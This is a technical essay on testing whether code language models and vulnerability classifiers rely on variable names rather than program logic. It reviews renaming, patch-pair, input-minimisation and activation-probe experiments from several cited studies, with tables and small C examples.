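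GPT-4o-mini may have followed the donor names in about 24% of cases, or it may have guessed in about 48% because the names and code conflicted, and been right half the time. Adding a third, unrelated description to the choices would distinguish these explanations. A model that guesses would pick the unrelated description about as often as the donor's, while one that follows the names would pick the donor's.

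Shen and colleagues made a similar comparison with written summaries. Summaries of code with donor names were closest to the right description, but they were closer to the donor's description than to a random one, which guessing would not produce. Some of this resemblance may come from summaries that merely repeat the new names, but on balance the names do influence the answers.

The contrast is even sharper in code completion, where the models had to finish partly written functions from HumanEval, a public set of small Python problems. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 86.2% of the problems with the original names, 89.4% with placeholders and 57.5% with donor names.

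In one of the printed examples, the original function computes the mean absolute deviation of a list, and GPT-3.5-turbo saw only the signature and a first line that computes the mean. When the function was named `even_odd_count`, the model wrote code to count even and odd numbers. Shen and colleagues describe this as following the name against the evidence of the code. But a function's name is a reasonable guide to what its unwritten half should do, and a human programmer might have done the same.

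More surprisingly, GPT-3.5-turbo correctly completed the version with placeholders. A function that starts by computing a mean could go on to compute a variance or many other things, and according to the paper, the model received neither the problem description nor the tests. It had probably memorised the problem, in which case good scores with placeholders in this task partly reflect memorisation.

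Other studies also find that misleading names do more harm than missing ones. In *NameTrap* (2026), misleading names affected coding agents' behaviour far more often than random or neutral names did. When Le and colleagues compared small models with students, misleading names lowered DeepSeek-R1 7B's accuracy from 58% to 38% in JavaScript, but only from 70% to 65% in Python. Each language had only ten functions, so a few of them could account for the difference.

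Le and colleagues used a larger set of programs to test whether new names do more harm when they are further in meaning from the originals. Models were right 33.1% of the time on the fifth of cases with the greatest distance, against 31.7% in a comparison group with little distance. More distant names might be expected to do more harm if misleading names steer the answer, so this result is evidence against a simple steering effect. The evidence is weak because a name can be far from the original without suggesting any particular wrong output.

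### Edits that leave the names alone

If a model is sensitive to any change in its input, edits that do not change the names should also lower its score. Shen and colleagues made such an edit when they inserted dead code as a control for the binding block. The table shows accuracy when accepting or rejecting a description.

| Model | Original names | Original names, dead code | Placeholders | Placeholders, dead code | Placeholders, binding block |
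|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 78.27% | 64.00% | 71.46% | 56.15% | 53.70% |
| LLaMA3 70B | 93.96% | 93.10% | 87.56% | 88.11% | 85.86% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 90.52% | 89.69% | 85.26% | 86.60% | 83.67% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.26% | 87.75% | 79.73% | 79.34% | 75.51% |

Adding dead code lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's score by 14 points, even though every name stayed the same. Replacing names with placeholders lowered it less, by 11 points if the placeholder score is 67.61% or by 7 if it is 71.46%. The paper gives both figures. The higher one also appears in the main results as the score for near-synonyms, so someone may have copied it from the wrong column.

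Without this control, the binding block would seem to have lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's score by almost 18 points. Compared with the dead-code version, it lowered the score by only 2.5 points, within the range of 2.3 to 3.8 points that the other models lost.

The control has to use the same model and task as the main test. In this task, the other three models lost less than a point from dead code. When DeepSeek-Coder-V2 wrote summaries, placeholders lowered its ROUGE-L score from 19.92 to 15.94, and dead code lowered it to 17.08, a drop about 70% as large. ROUGE-L measures word overlap with a human-written description on a scale of 0 to 100.

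Changes to structure can also serve as a control. In the output-prediction tests by Spiess and colleagues, Nemotron 7B lost 2.3 points when they renamed the variables and 9.8 when they restructured the programs. Qwen2.5 14B lost 6.5 points from renaming but gained 5.0 from restructuring, so only its loss from renaming looks specific to names.

An even smaller edit keeps the words in a name and changes only how the model receives them. Language models process text as tokens, which are often fragments of words. *TokDrift* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025) changed the style of names, for example from `sortedLst` to `sorted_lst`. One model's tokenizer splits the first into three tokens and the second into two. Across nine models that fixed, explained or translated code, each such change moved average accuracy by less than one point but reversed about 9% of the affected results. DeepSeek-Coder 33B's results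 changed in 10.8% of cases where a name broke into different fragments and in 6.6% of cases where the fragments stayed the same.

A flip rate of 9% after renaming is therefore weak evidence that a model depends on what names mean. These models had to write long answers, in which one early difference can change everything that follows, so yes-or-no labels may be steadier. An experimenter can check by changing `log_user_bad` to `logUserBad` throughout the test set and counting the flips. Both names contain the word "bad", so any flips come from the change in the name's form.

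### When the code settles the answer

Removing a name takes away information in many tasks, including code summarisation. Two further results from Shen and colleagues show how much summary scores depend on words. When they replaced one name at a time, the average score was 16.8 after replacing the function's name, 18.5 after replacing a parameter and 19.0 after replacing a local variable, although the function's name usually appeared only once. They also shuffled every token in the code, which destroyed its structure but kept its words. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 15.04 on the shuffled code, about the same as the 14.97 it scored on unshuffled code with placeholder names.

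A fall in such a score doesn't show that a model relied too much on names, because that requires a test in which the rest of the code is enough to determine the answer. Shen and colleagues built such a test from 317 variables in 217 Python projects. The model had to choose each variable's type from 15 options, and the surrounding code always determined the answer. For example, a variable that starts at 0 and only ever has 1 added to it is an integer, whatever its name. The researchers replaced only the name of the variable being tested, using either a placeholder or a real name associated with a different type.

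| Model | Original name | Placeholder | Misleading name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.2% | 90.2% | 87.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.6% | 79.5% | 84.9% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 90.5% | 88.3% | 89.0% |

None of the changes from the original was statistically significant. The only significant difference was that GPT-4o-mini did 5.4 points better with misleading names than with placeholders. If the model relied on names, it should have done worse with the misleading ones.

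The test is precise enough to rule out losses as large as the 20 to 40 points that donor names caused in the choice between descriptions. It could easily miss a loss of three or four points, because the 95% interval for that 5.4-point difference runs from 1.2 to 9.8.

Shen and colleagues attribute the small effects to the evidence in the surrounding code. But this test changed only one name per program, while the main tests changed every eligible name, so a model could have relied on the neighbouring names, which were still accurate. Renaming those too would show whether the code alone was enough.

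The design also works well for vulnerability detection. An experimenter can select functions that contain both the buffer's size and the unchecked copy, which is all a reader needs to find the flaw. If renaming lowers a classifier's accuracy on these functions, lost information cannot be the reason.

### Warnings and retraining in Face/Off

Shen and colleagues also tried to make the larger models less dependent on names by giving them examples of renamed code, or by warning them that names might have changed and telling them to substitute placeholders before summarising. Several scores on code with donor names improved, but no prompt closed the gap. A model that replaced every name correctly would score as well as it does on code with placeholders, but GPT-3.5-turbo and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 stayed below that level even with the best prompt.

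For the smaller models, the training data was changed instead. The mixed data was half original code and half code with placeholders. The table gives ROUGE-L scores for summaries.

| Model | Training data | Original names | Placeholders | Donor names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | original | 19.50 | 13.75 | 9.84 |
| CodeBERT | placeholders | 18.49 | 15.83 | 13.83 |
| CodeBERT | mixed | 19.31 | 15.91 | 10.37 |
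| CodeT5 | original | 22.64 | 16.75 | 11.69 |
| CodeT5 | placeholders | 20.85 | 19.24 | 14.95 |
| CodeT5 | mixed | 22.68 | 19.28 | 12.34 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | original | 22.22 | 13.63 | 12.31 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | placeholders | 20.73 | 17.87 | 15.95 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | mixed | 21.34 | 17.81 | 13.17 |

Training on placeholders narrowed the gap between scores on original and renamed code for every model, but lowered scores on original code by 1.0 to 1.8 points. By the formula above, retraining recovered 36% of CodeBERT's fall, 42% of CodeT5's and 49% of DeepSeek-Coder's. Shen and colleagues see the remaining gap as a sign that the models' overemphasis on names is entrenched. Lost information seems a simpler explanation for much of the gap, since human descriptions often reuse words from the names, and a model that can't see the names will match fewer of those words.

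The scores with donor names are better evidence that the models kept relying on names. Mixed training helped all three models cope with placeholders but helped much less with donor names. The gap between the two conditions grew from 3.9 to 5.5 points for CodeBERT, from 5.1 to 6.9 for CodeT5 and from 1.3 to 4.6 for DeepSeek-Coder. This makes sense because every real name in the mixed data still matched its code, so the models could learn to work without names, but nothing in the data taught them to ignore the names that were present.

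The paper acknowledges several limits. Its evidence comes from the models' outputs, which do not show the internal cause of a lower score, and the public test problems may have been in the training data. Placeholders and donor names are stress tests, so the results do not estimate how often models fail on everyday code. The models also saw short pieces of code without the documentation and tools that a developer would use.

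Face/Off, published in 2026, uses only models from 2024 or earlier. Current models are much stronger and may show effects of a different size.

### Metrics that should not have changed

When Chiu renamed the code in a random split of Devign, the score of the classifier that used only five measurements also fell. The paper concludes that the measurements are a more stable signal than words, but renaming should not have changed the measurements at all.

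The five metrics are the number of non-blank lines, the approximate number of independent paths through the function, the number of tokens, the maximum nesting depth of braces and the number of parameters. None depends on how a name is spelled. The classifier is a fixed formula of these five numbers, so its ranking of the functions can change only if at least one of them changes.

The paper doesn't report which metrics changed, but its method suggests which ones could have. The tool replaced every word outside a list of C keywords with `ID`. This doesn't change the number of tokens, and it probably left line breaks and braces alone. The path count is more likely to have changed because it depends on recognising words such as `if` and `case`. If the list left out `case`, the count would have missed those branches. The parameter count could also have changed if `void` was missing, since `(void)`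 in C means no parameters and `(ID)` looks like one.

These two metrics are the most likely causes, but this is a guess about code that the paper does not print. A quick, direct check would be to compute each metric before and after renaming, count the functions where it differs, and then restore the old values one metric at a time to see which one brings the score back.

An error in the metrics could also explain some of the small gains Chiu found across projects, since the largest gain, 0.028, was for the classifier that was never given any names.

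### From the pattern of results to an explanation

The order of these steps matters, because a fault found early can make the later results meaningless.

1. Test a classifier that cannot read names on both versions. If its score changes, the rewrite has a side effect, and the experimenter should repair the tool before going on. Check the labels and the length of the input at the same stage.

2. Test a classifier that reads only names. It should fall to chance on the renamed set, as one did in Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, where its AUROC went from 0.602 to 0.492. If it stays above chance, some of the cue has survived.

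3. Compare the fall in accuracy with the fall in AUROC. If only accuracy fell, the classifier still ranks the functions as well as before and its threshold no longer fits.

4. Make harmless edits that keep the words in the names, such as dead code or a change from `log_user_bad` to `logUserBad`. If they lower the score about as much as renaming does, the classifier is sensitive to unfamiliar input in general. Try ordinary words from an unrelated field too, to see how much of the harm comes from the strangeness of the placeholders.

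5. Test the functions whose code settles the label. If accuracy falls there as well, the classifier relied on a cue it did not need. If it falls only on the other functions, the names supplied information that was missing from the code.

6. Retrain on renamed code. A large recovery means that the renamed code still contains something that predicts the label. To check that it isn't another shortcut, repeat the search for residual cues. If there is little recovery, either the information has gone or this kind of classifier cannot extract it.

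7. Test a conflict set, whatever happened with placeholders. If placeholders do no harm but accuracy collapses when names and code disagree, the classifier can read the code but lets the names overrule it.

Suppose the classifier that fell from 90% to 75% kept the same score on the control without names, lost one point each to dead code and to changes in name style, and reached 87% on renamed code after retraining. Retraining would then have recovered twelve of the fifteen lost points. If accuracy on functions whose code alone determines the label fell from 91% to 77%, the classifier was relying on names it did not need. If it fell only from 91% to 89% on those functions and retraining reached just 77%, most of the loss would come from missing information, and the classifier would need to see more of the program.

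## What a stable score does and does not show

If a classifier keeps its score after the renaming, it did not need the original names to reach that score on those programs, within the test's margin of error. It may still need the names on other programs, or rely on cues that the renaming left in place.

A stable score also does not show that the classifier ignores names. Suppose a classifier trained on Juliet has learned to answer "vulnerable" whenever a function contains the word "bad" or lacks `static void`. Removing the names would not change its answers, because checking for `static void` is enough to get them right. But adding "bad" to the names of the safe functions would make it get nearly all of them wrong.

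A classifier that labels every function "safe" gets the same score before and after obfuscation. Its accuracy reveals the problem, but other failures are harder to detect. If most of the vulnerable functions in a corpus parse files and most of the safe ones print menus, a classifier can score well by recognising code that parses files. No semantics-preserving transformation can expose this shortcut, because the transformed code still parses files.

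### Edits that change the label

A second kind of test is therefore necessary, in which the label changes and almost everything else stays the same. With T still standing for a rewrite that preserves the label, let F be an edit that reverses it. A classifier that has learned the concept should meet two conditions:

- invariance: f(T(x)) = f(x),
- sensitivity: f(F(x)) ≠ f(x).

Patch pairs provide such edits ready-made, and an experimenter can also write new ones. Here is a repaired version of the function that copies a name into a 16-character buffer, after renaming:

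```c
void func412(const char *var087) {
    char var305[16];
    if (strlen(var087) < 16)
        strcpy(var305, var087);
}
```

Changing `<` to `<=` makes the function vulnerable again, because a 16-character name now passes the check but needs 17 bytes, including the null terminator. A classifier that flags every function containing `strcpy`, or one that relies on the topic of the code, gives the same answer before and after the edit.

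### Six classifiers, eleven rewrites and their patches

Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, ran both kinds of test on the same classifiers. They fine-tuned six language models for code, five of them from a public leaderboard for vulnerability detection. They used two corpora. Devign contains about 26,400 C functions, 45.6% of them labelled vulnerable. VulDeePecker contains C and C++ samples, from which they removed duplicates and words that revealed the label.

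Their eleven rewrites included renaming the parameters, renaming the function, reordering the parameters, deleting comments and inserting code that never runs. The eleventh applied one of the other ten, chosen at random, to each function. The table gives the average change from the score on original code, in percentage points.

| Training code | Test code | Devign, accuracy | VulDeePecker, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
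| Original | Rewritten | −2.5 | −4.3 |
| Rewritten in the same way | Rewritten | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| Rewritten in a different way | Rewritten | −3.2 | −5.9 |

Training on code with the same rewrite recovered 69.0% of the loss on Devign and 66.2% on VulDeePecker, averaged over the models. Training on code with a different rewrite increased the loss by 30.2% on Devign and 77.5% on VulDeePecker. Risse and Böhme conclude that the models overfit to whatever features the training rewrite introduces.

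The extra loss is small in absolute terms, since the 30.2% is a rise from 2.5 to 3.2 points. Another possible explanation is that the models became slightly worse at everything because the rewritten functions replaced the originals in training instead of being added to them. Testing those models on original code would show whether they did, but the procedure does not include that test.

Variety in training seems to help. The models regained part of the lost performance when each training function received a random rewrite from those not used in the test. But several of the rewrites insert comments, so the models may have been trained on something close to the test.

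Renaming the parameters, renaming the function and deleting comments each lowered scores by about one point or less. Reordering the parameters lowered them by 2.3 to 10.6 points, depending on the model, and adding a call to a new function lowered them by 1.8 to 18.1. An experimenter who tested only the renamings might have concluded that the classifiers had learned the concept rather than the words.

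Results on patched code contradict this. Risse and Böhme built VulnPatchPairs by pairing each vulnerable function in Devign with its repaired version. The dataset has about 26,200 functions, half of them vulnerable. The table gives accuracy.

| Model | Trained on Devign, tested on Devign | Trained on Devign, tested on pairs | Trained on pairs, tested on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | 69.3% | 41.4% | 61.6% |
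| CoTexT | 67.3% | 50.3% | 60.7% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 65.5% | 34.2% | 59.6% |
| CodeBERT | 65.1% | 29.4% | 57.1% |
| VulBERTa | 63.9% | 52.7% | 60.2% |
| PLBART | 63.3% | 52.4% | 59.8% |

A classifier that gives both versions of a function the same answer gets one of them right, so it scores exactly 50%. If r is the share of pairs with both versions right and v the share with both wrong, then

accuracy on pairs = 1/2 + (r − v)/2.

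CodeBERT's 29.4% means that v exceeds r by 41 percentage points. Risse and Böhme describe all six models as unable to distinguish vulnerable functions from their patches. That description fits CoTexT, VulBERTa and PLBART, but CodeBERT distinguished many of the pairs and labelled them the wrong way round.

CoTexT's F1 score on the pairs, 0.667, is the highest of the six, but a classifier that labels every sample vulnerable would get the same score, so the choice of measure also matters.

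Functions wrongly labelled vulnerable can pull accuracy towards 50%, but they cannot explain results below 50%. Risse and Böhme checked 100 functions labelled vulnerable in Devign and confirmed a flaw in 68. If the older version of a function never had a flaw, a perfect detector would call both versions safe and score 50% on that pair.

One possible cause is that the two halves came from different sources. The vulnerable versions are from the published corpus, while Risse and Böhme extracted the repaired ones from the projects' repositories. If the two methods left different spacing or comments, the classifiers may have reacted to that. One could test this by extracting the vulnerable versions again, in the same way as the repaired ones, and counting how many answers change.

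Training on pairs raised accuracy on pairs to about 60%, but these models averaged only 55.9% on the ordinary Devign test, where always answering "safe" would score 54.4%.

### Longer functions look more dangerous

Length is another cause of reversed answers, and the evidence for it is better. Bian, Li and colleagues (2026) studied pairs from PrimeVul in *Mitigating fix reversal*. Their measure, PairRank, is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the vulnerable version the higher probability of being vulnerable, with ties counting half. It needs no threshold, and guessing gives 50%. All four fine-tuned code models they report on, including CodeBERT, scored below 50%.

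In PrimeVul's training data, 0.27% of the functions in the shortest fifth are vulnerable, compared with 9.38% in the longest fifth. A classifier can therefore score better by treating length as a sign of vulnerability. But the repaired version is longer in 81.1% of the training pairs. When a repair lengthened the function by more than 15%, CodeBERT ranked the vulnerable version higher in only 25.8% of pairs.

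To separate the effect of length from that of content, Bian and colleagues padded the vulnerable versions with wordless comments where the repair would go. The padding did not change what the code did, but it could still raise a model's predicted probability of a vulnerability. For example, CodeBERT missed the flaw in a function that reads ZIP files, but flagged it as vulnerable once the padding added as many tokens as the repair would have.

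Ranking PrimeVul functions by length alone gives about the same AUROC as CodeBERT. This ranking would pass any renaming test that kept the token count the same, but it would put at least 81.1% of the training pairs in the wrong order. Bian and colleagues built a detector that limits the influence of length. It reached a PairRank of 59.4%, which is better than the other methods they compared but still not far above guessing.

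Pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions also need a check on input length. Among vulnerable training functions with more than 4,000 tokens, 79% of the repairs lie entirely beyond CodeBERT's input limit. For these pairs, the model receives the same input twice, so its identical outputs are not evidence of what it learned.

Larger models have the same difficulty, but less severely. *TREAT* (2025) reports a marked drop in balanced accuracy on PrimeVul's pairs even for the best models it tested, though stronger ones have appeared since. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned models to reason in writing before answering, the models raised fewer false alarms on patches but also found fewer of the vulnerabilities. Some of the reduction in false alarms may therefore come from a general shift toward answering "safe".

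The obvious remedy is to train directly on pairs, as *PatchCon* (2026) does by giving extra weight to the contrast between a function and its patched version. Its model distinguished the two better than the other models compared, even on vulnerabilities absent from its training data.

### Preserving and changing the same program

Patches vary in size and in what they alter, so pairs are hard to compare with renamings. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study on Capability of Large Language Models*, applied edits that preserve behaviour and edits that change it to the same programs. Their framework, Empica, has four of each. The edits that preserve behaviour include renaming variables and turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop, while those that change it include negating a condition and replacing `+` with `%`.

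GPT-3.5 and three small open models each summarised Java and Python code, suggested a name for the function and predicted its output. Each model worked on solutions it had written itself, so that the code would be familiar. Robustness is the average similarity between a model's answers before and after an edit that preserves the code's behaviour. Sensitivity is one minus the average similarity after an edit that changes the behaviour. A model that always gave the same answer would score 1 for robustness and 0 for sensitivity.

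The last column of the table is not in the paper. It gives the difference between the two columns before it.

| Task | Similarity after preserving edit | Similarity after changing edit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Function name, Java (identical) | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Function name, Python (identical) | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| Output (identical) | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.11 |

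Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the models are better at robustness than at sensitivity. But a model that changed its answer at random 40% of the time would score 0.6 for robustness and 0.4 for sensitivity, which would support the same conclusion. A more informative measure is how much more often a model changes its answer when the code's behaviour changes than when only its form does. This difference is zero for a model that changes its answers at random or never changes them. When the models named functions or predicted outputs, they changed their answers slightly more often after changes in behaviour than after changes in form. For summaries, there was no difference.

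The summary result partly reflects how similarity was measured. The study compared numerical representations of the summaries, and these are very close for "returns true if n is prime" and "returns true if n is not prime". A correct summary of the changed code might therefore also have scored near 0.9. In the output test, a changed program can still return the same value for a particular input, but the study counts a correct repeated answer as a lack of sensitivity. Running the changed programs would show which answers should have stayed the same.

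Names also complicate the summaries. The paper's opening example removes the check for a negative balance from a function called `belowZero`, and a small model still describes the function as returning true if the total falls below zero. The function kept its name, so this is in effect an item from a conflict set. To test whether the model can detect the missing check without a misleading name, an experimenter has to rename the function before changing its behaviour.

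These scores are outdated because all four models are far behind current ones. The design is still useful, and it works for classifiers with little change.

### Coding style and other cues that survive renaming

The layout of code can predict its label as well as any word can. *Broken Promises* (Imgrund, Ganz and colleagues, 2023) trained five vulnerability detectors on BigVul and rewrote the test functions in several ways. CodeT5+ and LineVul are language models that read code as text, ReVeal and CGIN first turn it into a graph, and StackLSTM is an older type of neural network that reads it as a sequence. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on vulnerable functions and its accuracy on safe ones.

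| Test code | CodeT5+ | LineVul | ReVeal | CGIN | StackLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.6% | 93.1% | 63.6% | 61.6% | 62.8% |
| Reformatted in Google's style | 59.2% | 59.0% | 63.5% | 63.4% | 62.8% |
| Reformatted, variables renamed, comments removed | 50.7% | 50.4% | 62.3% | 58.0% | 61.0% |
| Obfuscated | 53.6% | 52.1% | 50.5% | 59.4% | 50.7% |

An automatic formatter, which changes only spacing and line breaks, lowered the scores of the two best models by about 35 points. An experimenter who had run only the test in the third row might have blamed the names for a loss of about 43 points, although most of that loss appears with the layout change alone. If a renaming tool also reprints code in a standard style, the experiment needs a control that reprints the code without renaming anything.

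Imgrund and colleagues think the other three models' scores held steady because these models rely on the causes of vulnerabilities. A simpler explanation is that layout mostly disappears when a tool converts code into a graph or a list of tokens, so the models could hardly have reacted to changes to it. ReVeal and StackLSTM also kept their scores when the variables lost their names. Despite both stable results, they fell to the level of guessing on obfuscated code, which had extra statements and functions and differently written numbers.

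However, a stable 63% is better than it looks. Only about 39% of the functions that BigVul labels vulnerable really are, so a perfect detector would have a balanced accuracy of about 70% against these labels. The 94.6% is suspicious because a model could not reach it just by detecting vulnerabilities.

Renaming that leaves the layout unchanged also leaves other shortcuts in place, such as the `static void` and cascade patterns in Juliet and the names of library functions. A model may also recognise a whole program from its structure and recall the label. Using code written after the model's training reduces that risk. An edit that reverses the label is a more direct test, because a model that relies on memory will give the old label.

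### Names that a model can work out

A model can still guess a name after it has been removed. Queyrut, Schiavoni and colleagues (2026), in *More Context, Mixed Results*, measured how often models guess correctly. They compiled 51 recent Java projects, replaced the names of classes, methods and fields (the variables that belong to an object) with three obfuscators, and turned the result back into source code. Three language models then proposed a name for each renamed item, across about 176,000 methods. Names from external libraries stayed readable.

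In one example, a method called `g` gets a web address, checks whether the file behind it is readable and logs any error. Qwen3-30B named it `isReadable`, its original name. The model restored three of the five missing names exactly and came close on the other two, with `getResource` for `getURL` and `logger` for `log`. The code still contained the library call `canRead`, so the model did not have to rely on structure alone.

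Exact recovery was much rarer overall. The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, restored 9.9% of the names when given only the method, and 16.4% when also given the rest of the class and the methods directly connected to it by calls. For fields, its best result was 32.9%. Scores that give partial credit are higher but harder to interpret. DeepSeek scored 60.4 on one such measure, but an older tool that never restored a name exactly scored 44.6.

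Some of these successes may come from memorization. The projects are newer than Qwen3-30B and OLMo, the third model, and Queyrut and colleagues removed methods that matched OLMo's published training data. DeepSeek came out later and may have been trained on the projects. Its best result is about twice Qwen3-30B's (8.4%) and two and a half times OLMo's (6.5%), and the study cannot show how much of the difference comes from memorization.

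Whether an inferred name counts for or against understanding depends on what the name describes. A model has to work out what a method does to infer the name `isReadable`, so inferring it is evidence of understanding. If a model could infer that `log_user_bad` was the right name for a function, it would have found the function's flaw.

A function's name usually describes its purpose, and a flaw seldom changes that purpose. Suppose a classifier has learned that functions called `parse_header` are usually vulnerable. If the function is renamed `func412`, the classifier may still recognize a header parser from the code and apply the same rule. Its score then doesn't drop on the renamed set, although it still relies on an association with a word and uses the function's purpose as a shortcut.

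Both versions in a patch pair parse headers and would suit the same name, so a classifier cannot tell them apart by inferring their purpose. Success on renamed pairs would therefore be evidence that the classifier uses something more specific than purpose. Success on unrelated renamed functions would not be, because those functions can differ in purpose.

### Shrinking the program

Even a correct answer on a pair does not show which lines the classifier relied on. Imgrund and colleagues describe a PHP function in which LineVul detected a real flaw, an unchecked type conversion, but gave the most attention to a harmless line that creates a matrix of decimal numbers. The tokens `float`, `{{` and `}}` occurred together 198 times in vulnerable training functions and 67 times in safe ones, although BigVul has about 13 times as many safe functions. Attention scores are only a rough guide to what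 drives an answer, so changing the input is a better test.

*Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization* adapts a debugging method that reduces a crashing input to the part that causes the crash. The adapted version searches for a small part of the program that the model still labels "vulnerable".

1. Take a program that the classifier correctly calls vulnerable and divide it into two pieces.
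2. Classify each piece alone, and also what is left when that piece is missing.
3. If any of these still gets the answer "vulnerable", discard the rest and continue with it.
4. If none does, divide the program into twice as many pieces and try again.
5. Stop when removing any single remaining element changes the answer. The result is called 1-minimal.
6. Check whether the original flaw is still there.

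If the classifier keeps its answer after the flaw is gone, it did not need the flaw to give that answer. In the vulnerable version of `func412`, which has no length check, a classifier that looks for `strcpy` may keep its answer even when only `strcpy(var305, var087);` is left. That line does not show the buffer's size, so the flaw is no longer visible. A classifier that compares sizes should change its answer as soon as the declaration `char var305[16]` is removed.

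Like renaming, this test can give the classifier unfamiliar input, in this case fragments of programs. The classifier might label a stray line vulnerable only because its training data contained no such fragments, so an experimenter should accept only cuts that leave a complete, valid program. Cutting can also create flaws, for example by removing a length check elsewhere in the function, so step 6 has to look for the original flaw and not just any flaw.

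Passing the shrinking test does not prove that a classifier learned the concept either. Shrinking a function would leave the same two lines for a classifier that compares sizes as for a rule that flags any function with both a character array and a `strcpy`. Adding the length check back would separate them, because the rule would still flag the function as vulnerable. Shrinking only shows whether the output depends on the code that causes the flaw, so a patch pair is needed to show whether it also depends on the code that prevents it.

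### Reading the two results together

The table gives the conclusion each combination of results supports. These conclusions assume that the labels are right, that the classifier can see the edited lines, and that it is more accurate on the original code than always giving the same answer would be.

| Answers after renaming | Answers on patch pairs | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly stable | Mostly right for both versions | The classifier responds to the repair and does not need the names. It may have learned the concept, or a habit of repairs such as an added `if`. Small edits in both directions, such as `<` to `<=` and back, can help to separate these. |
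| Mostly stable | Mostly the same for both versions | It relies on something that both versions share, such as topic, library calls or a remembered program. The stable score is no evidence that it learned the concept. |
| Mostly stable | Often reversed | It relies on a shortcut that repairs strengthen, such as length, or on a difference in how the two versions were prepared. |
| Often change | Mostly right for both versions | It detects the repair when the names are familiar. Repeat the pairs with renamed code to see whether that ability survives. |
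| Often change | Mostly the same for both versions | Names or general sensitivity to the text affect its answers, and nothing suggests that it detects the flaw. |
| Often change | Often reversed | Look for a fault in the data or the tools first. If there is none, the classifier depends on surface features in more than one way. |

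## Testing probes that read a model's internal activations

A probe reads a language model's activations instead of the function's text, but the names in the code affect those activations. A probe can therefore pick up a lexical cue as easily as any other classifier, so its success does not by itself show that the model recognises vulnerable code.

### Fitting a probe

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it computes a vector (a list of often several thousand numbers) for every token. An experimenter fits a probe in three steps:

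1. Run the model on each labelled training function and record the vectors at one layer.
2. Pool them into a single vector h(x), for example by averaging over the tokens, by taking the largest value of each number at any token, or by keeping only the last token's vector.
3. Find weights w and a constant b that make the score w·h(x) + b high for vulnerable functions and low for safe ones.

Training the probe does not change the language model. Logistic regression can find w by adjusting the weights until the predicted probabilities fit the labels. A simpler method subtracts the average activation vector of the safe functions from that of the vulnerable ones. Both methods use only the labels, so they will pick up any direction that separates the two groups.

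Suppose a model represents each function with two numbers. The first is +1 if the code can overflow a buffer and −1 if it can't, so the model represents the concept perfectly. The second is +3 for alarming names, −3 for reassuring names and 0 for placeholders. If names and code always agree in the training data, the vulnerable functions lie at (1, 3) and the safe ones at (−1, −3). A probe built from the difference between the two groups' averages then has weights proportional to (1, 3).

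| Names in a vulnerable function | Vector | Score with weights (1, 3) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming | (1, 3) | 1 + 9 = 10 | vulnerable |
| Placeholders | (1, 0) | 1 + 0 = 1 | vulnerable |
| Reassuring | (1, −3) | 1 − 9 = −8 | safe |

The weights (1, 0) would get all three right, but nothing in the training data favours them. With placeholders, the probe is still right, but by such a small margin that noise could change the answer. With reassuring names, it is wrong even though the model represents the overflow correctly. A probe's failure on a conflict set is therefore not evidence that the model lacks the concept.

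Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved a general version of this for probes that put the boundary as far as possible from both groups. Even if the concept's own features separate the labels perfectly, such a probe will also use correlated features if they separate the examples closest to the boundary, which may be only a few examples. The proof assumes that the concept and the other features occupy separate coordinates, which makes the concept easier to isolate than it is likely to be in a real model.

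Refitting a probe on better data, such as renamed code, can help. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) applies the same idea to image classifiers that had relied on the background of a picture. The researchers refitted only the last linear layer, using a small set of images in which the background no longer predicted the label, and the classifiers then relied mainly on the object in the foreground. The networks had already learned the right features but had given them too little weight. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports that one training method designed to reduce reliance on shortcuts also works largely by changing the weights of that last layer.

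### Control tasks

A powerful enough probe can also succeed by memorising its training data. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019) fitted probes to arbitrary labels in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. The real task was to name the part of speech of each word in a sentence, with 45 possible answers. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random answer that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn this only by memorising each word's answer. They call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and its accuracy on the control task selectivity.

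| Probe on ELMo, an older language model | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally good at the real task, but the neural network is much better at memorising, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Hewitt and Liang also found that a linear probe on ELMo's second layer was slightly less accurate than one on the first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that the first-layer probe is more accurate because probes can identify individual words more easily there.

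*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes the control task because a simple lookup table solves it, which makes it unlike real language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) also criticizes the method, after finding that control accuracy dropped substantially when the probes read a model with random weights, so that accuracy depends on the model's vectors as well as on the probe. Researchers still use control tasks, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, recommends them as a baseline.

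The main problem with using a control task to test for lexical cues is that it detects memorisation, not shortcuts. A probe that relies on the word "bad" will score well on Juliet's real labels and poorly on random ones, so its selectivity will be high. Shuffling the labels and refitting, as *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) does for probes on coding agents, has the same problem.

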